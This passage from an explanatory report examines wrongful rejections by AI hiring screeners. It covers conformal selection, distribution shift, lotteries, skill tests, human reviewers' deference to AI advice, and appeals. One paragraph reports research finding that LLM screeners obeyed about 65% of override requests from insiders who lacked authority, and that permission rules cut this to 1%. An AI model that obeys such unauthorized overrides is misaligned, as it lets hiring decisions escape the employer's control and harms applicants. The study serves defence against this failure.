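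Abstention helps only when the score shows that the case is uncertain. If a parser drops a skills column and a qualified applicant's score falls from 2.1 to 0.3, the screener will reject that person without referring the case for human review.

### Limiting the share of unqualified people

Conformal selection uses past applicants to choose a shortlist on which, on average, no more than a set share of people are unqualified. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, developed it for problems such as hiring and drug discovery. It works with any scoring model, but the employer needs n past applicants whose outcomes it knows and whom it didn't use to train the model. A simple version gives each new applicant the value

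p = (1 + number of unqualified past applicants who scored at least as high) / (n + 1)

A low p means that unqualified people rarely score as well as this applicant. With m new applicants and a target share q, the employer finds the largest k for which at least k applicants have p ≤ qk/m, and shortlists everyone whose p is within that limit.

Suppose there are 19 past applicants, and the unqualified ones scored 88, 75, 72, 60 and below 55. The employer has five new applicants and a target of 20%.

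| Applicant | Score | p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| B | 90 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| C | 85 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| D | 70 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| E | 55 | 5/20 = 0.25 |

Shortlisting all five would require every p to be at most 0.20, but E's is higher. For four, the limit is 0.16, which D exceeds. For three, it is 0.12, which A, B and C all meet, so the employer shortlists them.

Jin and Candès tested the method on a public dataset of 215 job applicants, counting those who received a job offer as qualified. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average share of unqualified people on the shortlist stayed within the target. With a target of 20%, two of the three versions shortlisted almost all qualified applicants. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) adapts the method to applicants who arrive one after another, and its error rate was close to the 20% target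 in a test on 1,500 recruitment records. *Diversifying conformal selections* (Nair, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adds a way to choose a more varied shortlist under the same limit.

None of these guarantees limits wrongful rejections. D and E may both be qualified, and an empty shortlist would meet any target because it contains no unqualified people. Even with no shift, a 20% target in the running example produces a shortlist of about 565 people, 452 of them qualified, so recall is only 45%.

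Jin and Candès suggest reversing the outcomes, so that the limit applies to the share of qualified people among those rejected. This addresses wrongful rejections, but the employer has to choose the limit carefully. If 10% of applicants are qualified, a limit of 10% would allow the employer to reject everybody. To keep wrongful rejections to 200 out of 8,300 rejections, the limit would have to be about 2.4%.

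### When the applicants differ from the records

The basic method assumes that past and new applicants come from the same population. Under covariate shift, the employer can correct for a changed mix by weighting past applicants. In Jin and Candès (2023), *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, each applicant's weight w is the share of such applicants now divided by their share in the records. The formula becomes

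p = (w of the new applicant + total w of unqualified past applicants who scored at least as high) / (w of the new applicant + total w of all past applicants)

Suppose 4 of the 19 past applicants came from a certain job board, including the unqualified one who scored 88. The board used to supply 20% of applicants and now supplies 60%, so its applicants get a weight of 3 and the rest get 0.5. The total weight of the past applicants is 19.5. If C also came from the board, C's p rises from 0.10 to (3 + 3)/(3 + 19.5), or 0.27, which is too high for a place on the shortlist. The unqualified applicant's higher weight accounts for the possibility of more such people from the board this year. The final selection step also has to change, because the weighted values depend on one another in a way that can break the original guarantee.

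The weights can correct only for differences that the records cover, so they can't make up for missing outcomes for applicants below a cutoff that the employer has always applied.

The weights also can't correct for concept drift, because they change how much each past applicant counts but not how that person's score related to their outcome. The table applies both methods to the writing tool in Case B with a 20% target. It assumes that the employer has many past outcomes for applicants at every score and weights those applicants by how common their scores have become.

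| | People shortlisted | Share unqualified | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the writing tool | 565 | 20% | 45% |
| After, without weights | 4,100 | 81% | 78% |
| After, with weights | 1,260 | 67% | 42% |

Without weights, the method treats the surge in high scores as a surge in qualified people. Weighting shortens the list, but two thirds of the people on it are still unqualified because the records come from a time when a high score was better evidence that someone was qualified.

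Label shift can break the guarantee too. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, shows that with large samples the share of unqualified people on the shortlist can reach

r × min(1, q/p₀)

where p₀ is the unqualified share of the records and r is their share of new applicants. If the records are 20% unqualified and the new applicants 80%, a target of 10% can produce a shortlist that is 40% unqualified. The extra applicants in Case A would have a much smaller effect, raising a 20% target to at most about 21%. The danger is greater for an employer whose records consist mostly of successful hires.

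Choi's remedy is to take a random sample of the new applicants, have someone check which of them are qualified, and calibrate on the results. This also works under concept drift, because the sample shows how this year's scores relate to qualification. An employer that already reviews a random sample of rejections could include people who passed and also use the results for calibration.

A small sample limits what the method can select. With 99 people in the sample, no applicant's p can be below 0.01. For a pool of 10,000 and a target of 20%, the employer then has to shortlist either nobody or at least 500 people. Choi tested the methods on simulated data and molecules, so their performance on job applications is uncertain.

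### Giving low scorers a chance

The previous methods use the scores more carefully, but they still give few chances to people unlike those in the records. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li and colleagues treat each interview partly as a way to learn. Their algorithm favors applicants with "statistical upside potential", meaning people who might be very good but about whom the employer has little evidence. One way to do this is to add a bonus for uncertainty:

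score = estimated chance of success + c × uncertainty of the estimate

Suppose 30% of 400 past interviewees with a common background did well, and 3 of 12 with a rare one did. The estimated success rates are 30% and 25%, with standard errors of 2.3 and 12.5 points. If the employer scores applicants by adding one standard error to the estimate, the scores are 32.3 and 37.5, so it interviews the applicant with the rare background first. If the success rate for that background is still 25% after 300 interviews, the score falls to 27.5 and applicants with that background no longer come first.

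Li and colleagues conclude that such algorithms could be both more efficient and more equitable. Their evidence depends on the estimates for rejected applicants described earlier, so it is weaker than evidence from a live trial. The method requires interviewing some people who look less promising. After concept drift, the employer should give old results less weight, or the algorithm will assign too little uncertainty to backgrounds already in its data.

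A partial lottery gives more people a chance without estimating anyone's potential. In the running example, the employer could give 1,200 of its 1,700 places to the top scorers and fill the other 500 by lot from the next 1,000 people. The shortlist would then contain about 780 qualified people instead of 800. In Case B, where scores are less informative, the shortlist would lose only about 8 qualified people.

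A lottery among borderline applicants spreads wrongful rejections more evenly across them, though it doesn't reduce the total that year. It also keeps employers with the same vendor from all rejecting the same borderline people. Because chance decides who gets an interview, the employer can later check whether the higher-scoring people in the draw did better.

An employer could also use several models and pass anyone whom at least one of them accepts. If two models each pass 80% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified ones, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they pass 96% of qualified people and 19% of unqualified ones. With 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of them qualified, recruiters would have 2,670 applications to read, 960 of them from qualified people. Lowering one model's cutoff until it passed the same number of applications would find about 900 qualified people. The gain disappears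 if both models make the same mistakes, which is a real risk with language models that prefer the same kind of writing.

### Testing the skill itself

A test of the work can provide evidence that the application lacks. Suppose the employer in Case B gives every applicant a short test on which qualified people average 1.5 standard deviations higher than unqualified people. If the test result is independent of the application score within each group, the best combination of the two raises recall from 50% to about 74%, with the same 1,700 places. But if the test takes 20 minutes, 10,000 applicants spend more than 3,300 hours on it, and most of them don't get an interview. Testing only those who pass the screener takes less time, but it can't help anyone the screener has already rejected.

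Employers can use AI to reduce the work of interviewing applicants. In a 2025 field experiment, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 job applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. In every group, human recruiters made the hiring decisions, using the interview and a standardized test. Applicants assigned to the AI interviewer got 12% more job offers than those assigned to a human, and 17% more of them were still in the job after 30 days. This suggests that automated interviews can collect useful evidence from many people. The experiment compared AI interviewers with human ones, so it doesn't show how many wrongful rejections an employer would avoid by replacing résumé screening with AI interviews.

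Skill tests can suffer from the same drift as cover letters. If applicants complete a writing or coding task at home, a language model may do most of the work, and the result will be a weaker measure of the applicant's skill. Supervising the task or asking applicants to explain and change their own work makes this harder, but both take staff time. If employees will use AI in the job, the employer can allow it in the test and choose tasks in which applicants have to find and correct the model's mistakes. The employer would then have to recheck the test whenever the tools improve, because a better model may be able to complete the task alone, and the test would no longer separate good applicants from weak ones.

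## Does human review catch the errors?

Human review can catch a wrongful rejection only if someone reads the rejected application and is willing to disagree with the classifier. Recruiters who see only a shortlist can't catch these errors. In a large experiment where people saw every candidate, they mostly followed the AI's recommendations.

### Which applications does the reviewer see?

In the running example, the screener passes 1,700 of 10,000 applications and wrongly rejects 200 qualified people. The number of those wrongful rejections a recruiter can catch depends on where in the process the employer has her review applications.

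If the reviewer reads only the applications the screener passes, she can't find any of the qualified people it rejected. She can remove some of the 900 unqualified people on the shortlist, but she may also turn down some of the 800 qualified ones.

If the reviewer sees every application with the screener's recommendation attached, she can find all 200 errors, but she has to read 10,000 applications. If she only has to confirm each rejection, she can still find all 200 by reading 8,300.

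Even then, the reviewer needs more information than the screener received. If a parser dropped the skills column, she has to open the original PDF to notice. If the job has changed, she has to know the new requirements. In Case B, where a writing tool raised unqualified applicants' scores, the applicants they displaced have no errors in their own files. To reinstate one of them, she has to lengthen the shortlist or remove someone else from it.

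Surveys rarely distinguish these arrangements. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 Resume Builder survey in which 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. The other 79% could include both an employer that reads every rejected résumé and one where a recruiter rejects 8,000 people with one click.

### How closely people follow the recommendation

Wilson and colleagues tested how biased advice affects people who see every candidate. They analysed 1,526 screening decisions by 528 Americans from an online research panel. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the résumés were about equally good, two from White men and two from Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was written for a different occupation. Participants made their first decision without AI and later ones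 with simulated AI recommendations, whose bias the researchers controlled.

For high-status jobs, participants without AI chose more White than non-White candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. When a less biased AI favored White candidates 74% of the time, participants did so 75% of the time.

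These figures probably overstate how often a recruiter would accept the rejection of an obviously strong applicant. The four main candidates were about equally qualified, so participants could follow the AI without turning down anyone clearly better. The results are more relevant to borderline applicants, whose qualifications are hard to tell apart.

The effect on wrongful rejections could still be large. Suppose a recruiter working alone would recognize 160 of the 200 qualified people. If seeing "reject" changed her mind in 90% of those cases, she would overturn only 16 of the rejections.

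Choices were less stereotyped among participants who first took an implicit association test, which measured how quickly they linked race with social status. The shift was about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons between the two task orders was statistically significant. The significant result concerned job type and task order, so it doesn't show that the test made people follow the AI less.

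Skepticism helped only with some biases. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by 4% on average when a severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49% when it went against them. People may resist a bias they recognize, but a new parser's errors would follow no familiar stereotype, so recruiters could easily miss them.

Professional experience may not be enough to protect reviewers from bad AI advice. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites earlier research in which even experienced recruiters who were skeptical of AI tended to accept its inconsistent advice. Explanations help only if reviewers read them, and in a lending experiment that Rand (2026) describes in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, participants often chose not to learn why an AI had flagged a borrower as riskier.

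People and software can work better together when people also search for candidates themselves. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters could review a recommended list before searching a database of more than 180,000 CVs, or skip the list. Those who used the list and then searched produced more gender-balanced results than either the algorithm or recruiters alone.

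However, recruiters decided when to use the list, partly based on how hard the job seemed to fill, so differences between jobs may explain some of the result. The study measured gender balance, not how many qualified people the recruiters missed. They viewed about 106 CVs per job, so they left most of the database unread.

### When overruling a test makes hiring worse

A recruiter who disagrees with a screener can also be wrong. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers saw the results and could overrule the test's recommendation. New employees stayed about 15% longer after the firms introduced the test. But among managers with similar applicants, those who more often overruled the test hired people who left sooner.

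A manager may overrule a test because she knows something it missed, or because she is biased or mistaken. Only the first reason should improve her hires, so the result suggests that many exceptions were mistakes. The result is an average, though, so it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake.

The finding is less relevant once a screener's inputs have shifted, because the score may have become less accurate while the manager's own information has not. Suppose that on a manager's rating, qualified applicants average 1 standard deviation above unqualified ones, and that the rating is independent of the screener's score within each group. The best way to rank applicants is then

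before the writing tool: 2.12 × score + 1 × rating

in Case B: 1.12 × score + 1 × rating

Each measure's weight is the gap between qualified and unqualified applicants' averages on it. After the shift, the manager's rating should get almost twice as much weight relative to the score. This holds only if she bases her rating on evidence the tool hasn't changed, such as a phone call. If she reads the same polished letters as the screener, her rating becomes less accurate too.

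An employer could therefore allow exceptions for a known fault, such as a bad parser, without letting every manager overrule the screener. If the screener is an LLM, the employer also has to control who can ask for an exception. Roy and colleagues found that models complied with about 65% of override requests from insiders who lacked the authority to make them. Clear permission rules, kept separate from the résumé text, could reduce that rate to 1%.

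### Confirming rejections at the "la Caixa" Foundation

The best published figures on people confirming an algorithm's rejections come from research funding. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona uses an algorithm to find "immature" biomedical proposals before peer review and flag them to a human overseer for possible removal, as Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues explain in *AI-assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals*. The system combines three AI models trained on successful past applications, according to Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*.

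In the round Nature describes, the system flagged 122 of 714 proposals. Two human reviewers reinstated 46 and rejected the other 76. The remaining 638 proposals went to peer review, and 34 received funding. CaixaResearch's *Results of the Call* also lists 34 funded projects for 2025.

The reviewers reversed 38% of the flags, so they were not approving every suggestion. These figures don't show whether they sent the right proposals on to peer review. About 5% of the peer-reviewed proposals won funding, so two or three of the 46 they sent on should have won if those were typical. Even if none did, that would be weak evidence against the reviewers, because it would happen by chance about 8% of the time. The 76 rejected proposals never reached peer review, so nobody knows how they would have done.

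Employers should likewise record what happens to the people their reviewers reinstate. The hiring example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists wrongly low scores as a risk. But the outcomes it lists are time-to-hire and the later performance of the people hired, and neither would reveal a wrongful rejection.

Human checks reduce the time the "la Caixa" Foundation saves. Its guidelines for a 2026 call assign three or four peer reviewers to each proposal. At that rate, rejecting 76 proposals early avoids 228 to 304 reviews. If both human reviewers read every flagged proposal, they do 244 checks. If a check took as long as a full review, the foundation would save the time of 60 reviews at most. A check is presumably quicker, so the saving should be larger.

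Science|Business reports that the foundation's evaluators are skeptical, and calls the idea contentious because language models can't understand proposals or explain their decisions. Whether models understand proposals is debatable, but the lack of an explanation is a practical problem because a reviewer who sees only a low score doesn't know what to check. Training on past winners could also disadvantage proposals in new fields. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026), a study of an Indian funding program, warns that early screening can exclude good proposals before any expert assesses them.

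### The cost of confirming 8,300 rejections

The foundation's reviewers had to check only 17% of the proposals. Confirming every rejection takes far more work in the running example, where the screener rejects 83% of applicants. The table assumes one minute per application, about the time Wilson and colleagues allowed for each qualified résumé. "Near the threshold" means at most 0.5 points below it.

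| | Applications to read | Hours | Qualified people within reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All rejections, before the writing tool | 8,300 | 138 | 200 |
| Near the threshold, before the writing tool | 1,170 | 20 | 110 |
| All rejections, Case B with 1,700 places | 8,300 | 138 | 500 |
| Near the threshold, Case B with 1,700 places | 1,430 | 24 | 190 |

If recruiters spend five minutes on each of the 1,700 shortlisted applications, they need 142 hours. Skimming each rejected application for one minute would roughly double that time. Spending five minutes on each instead would add 692 hours.

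Checking only the rejections near the threshold reaches more than half of the qualified people who were rejected, with about a seventh of the work and fewer mistaken reinstatements. Suppose reviewers recognize 80% of qualified applicants and wrongly approve 5% of the others. Before the writing tool, checking every rejection would reinstate 160 qualified people and 405 unqualified ones. Checking only those near the threshold would reinstate 88 qualified people and 53 unqualified ones.

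After the shift in Case B, this quicker check does not cover about 300 qualified people. To notice a problem of that size, an employer could also review the random sample of 300 rejections described earlier, which would take another five hours at the same pace.

### What applicants need in order to appeal

An appeal can bring a low-scoring application to a person's attention without anyone reading all 8,300. The applicant first has to know that software scored the application and how to challenge the result. To find a parser error, she needs to see the text and fields the software extracted. To show that the screener missed a qualification, she needs to know which requirements it marked as unmet.

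Other errors are much harder to contest. An applicant who lost her place because a writing tool raised other people's scores would find nothing wrong in her own file. If the screener lowered her score because of her style, the stated reason may not include that. The person hearing the appeal should therefore read the original documents before seeing the score, and must have the authority to change the decision.

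Under the "la Caixa" Foundation's guidelines for its 2026 call, applicants whose proposals fail the eligibility process are told by email and have no redress or appeal. Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz, who work at the foundation, say its algorithm is used at the content-eligibility stage. If it screens the 2026 call too, applicants have to rely entirely on the human overseer to catch its mistakes.

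Job seekers seem to want a person involved in hiring decisions. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), participants compared hypothetical hiring processes. They were about 27 to 28 percentage points more likely to prefer a process that involved a person than one in which AI decided alone. The right to appeal seemed to matter slightly more to them when a person was involved, but this result was exploratory and depended on which statistical model was used. The experiment measured preferences and did not test whether appeals correct errors.

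Employers and vendors don't seem to publish how often appeals against hiring screeners succeed. In the Texas school exams described earlier, about one in five rescoring requests led to a higher score, but a person can rescore an exam answer more easily than a recruiter can judge whether someone would do a job well.

Suppose half of the 200 wrongly rejected people in the running example appeal, along with 10% of the 8,100 unqualified people. Reviewers then have 910 appeals to read, 100 of them from qualified people. That is close to the yield from checking applications near the threshold, and appeals can also come from people who scored very low because of a parser error. But the yield depends on who appeals, and a qualified applicant who assumes the employer found someone better may never ask for a review.
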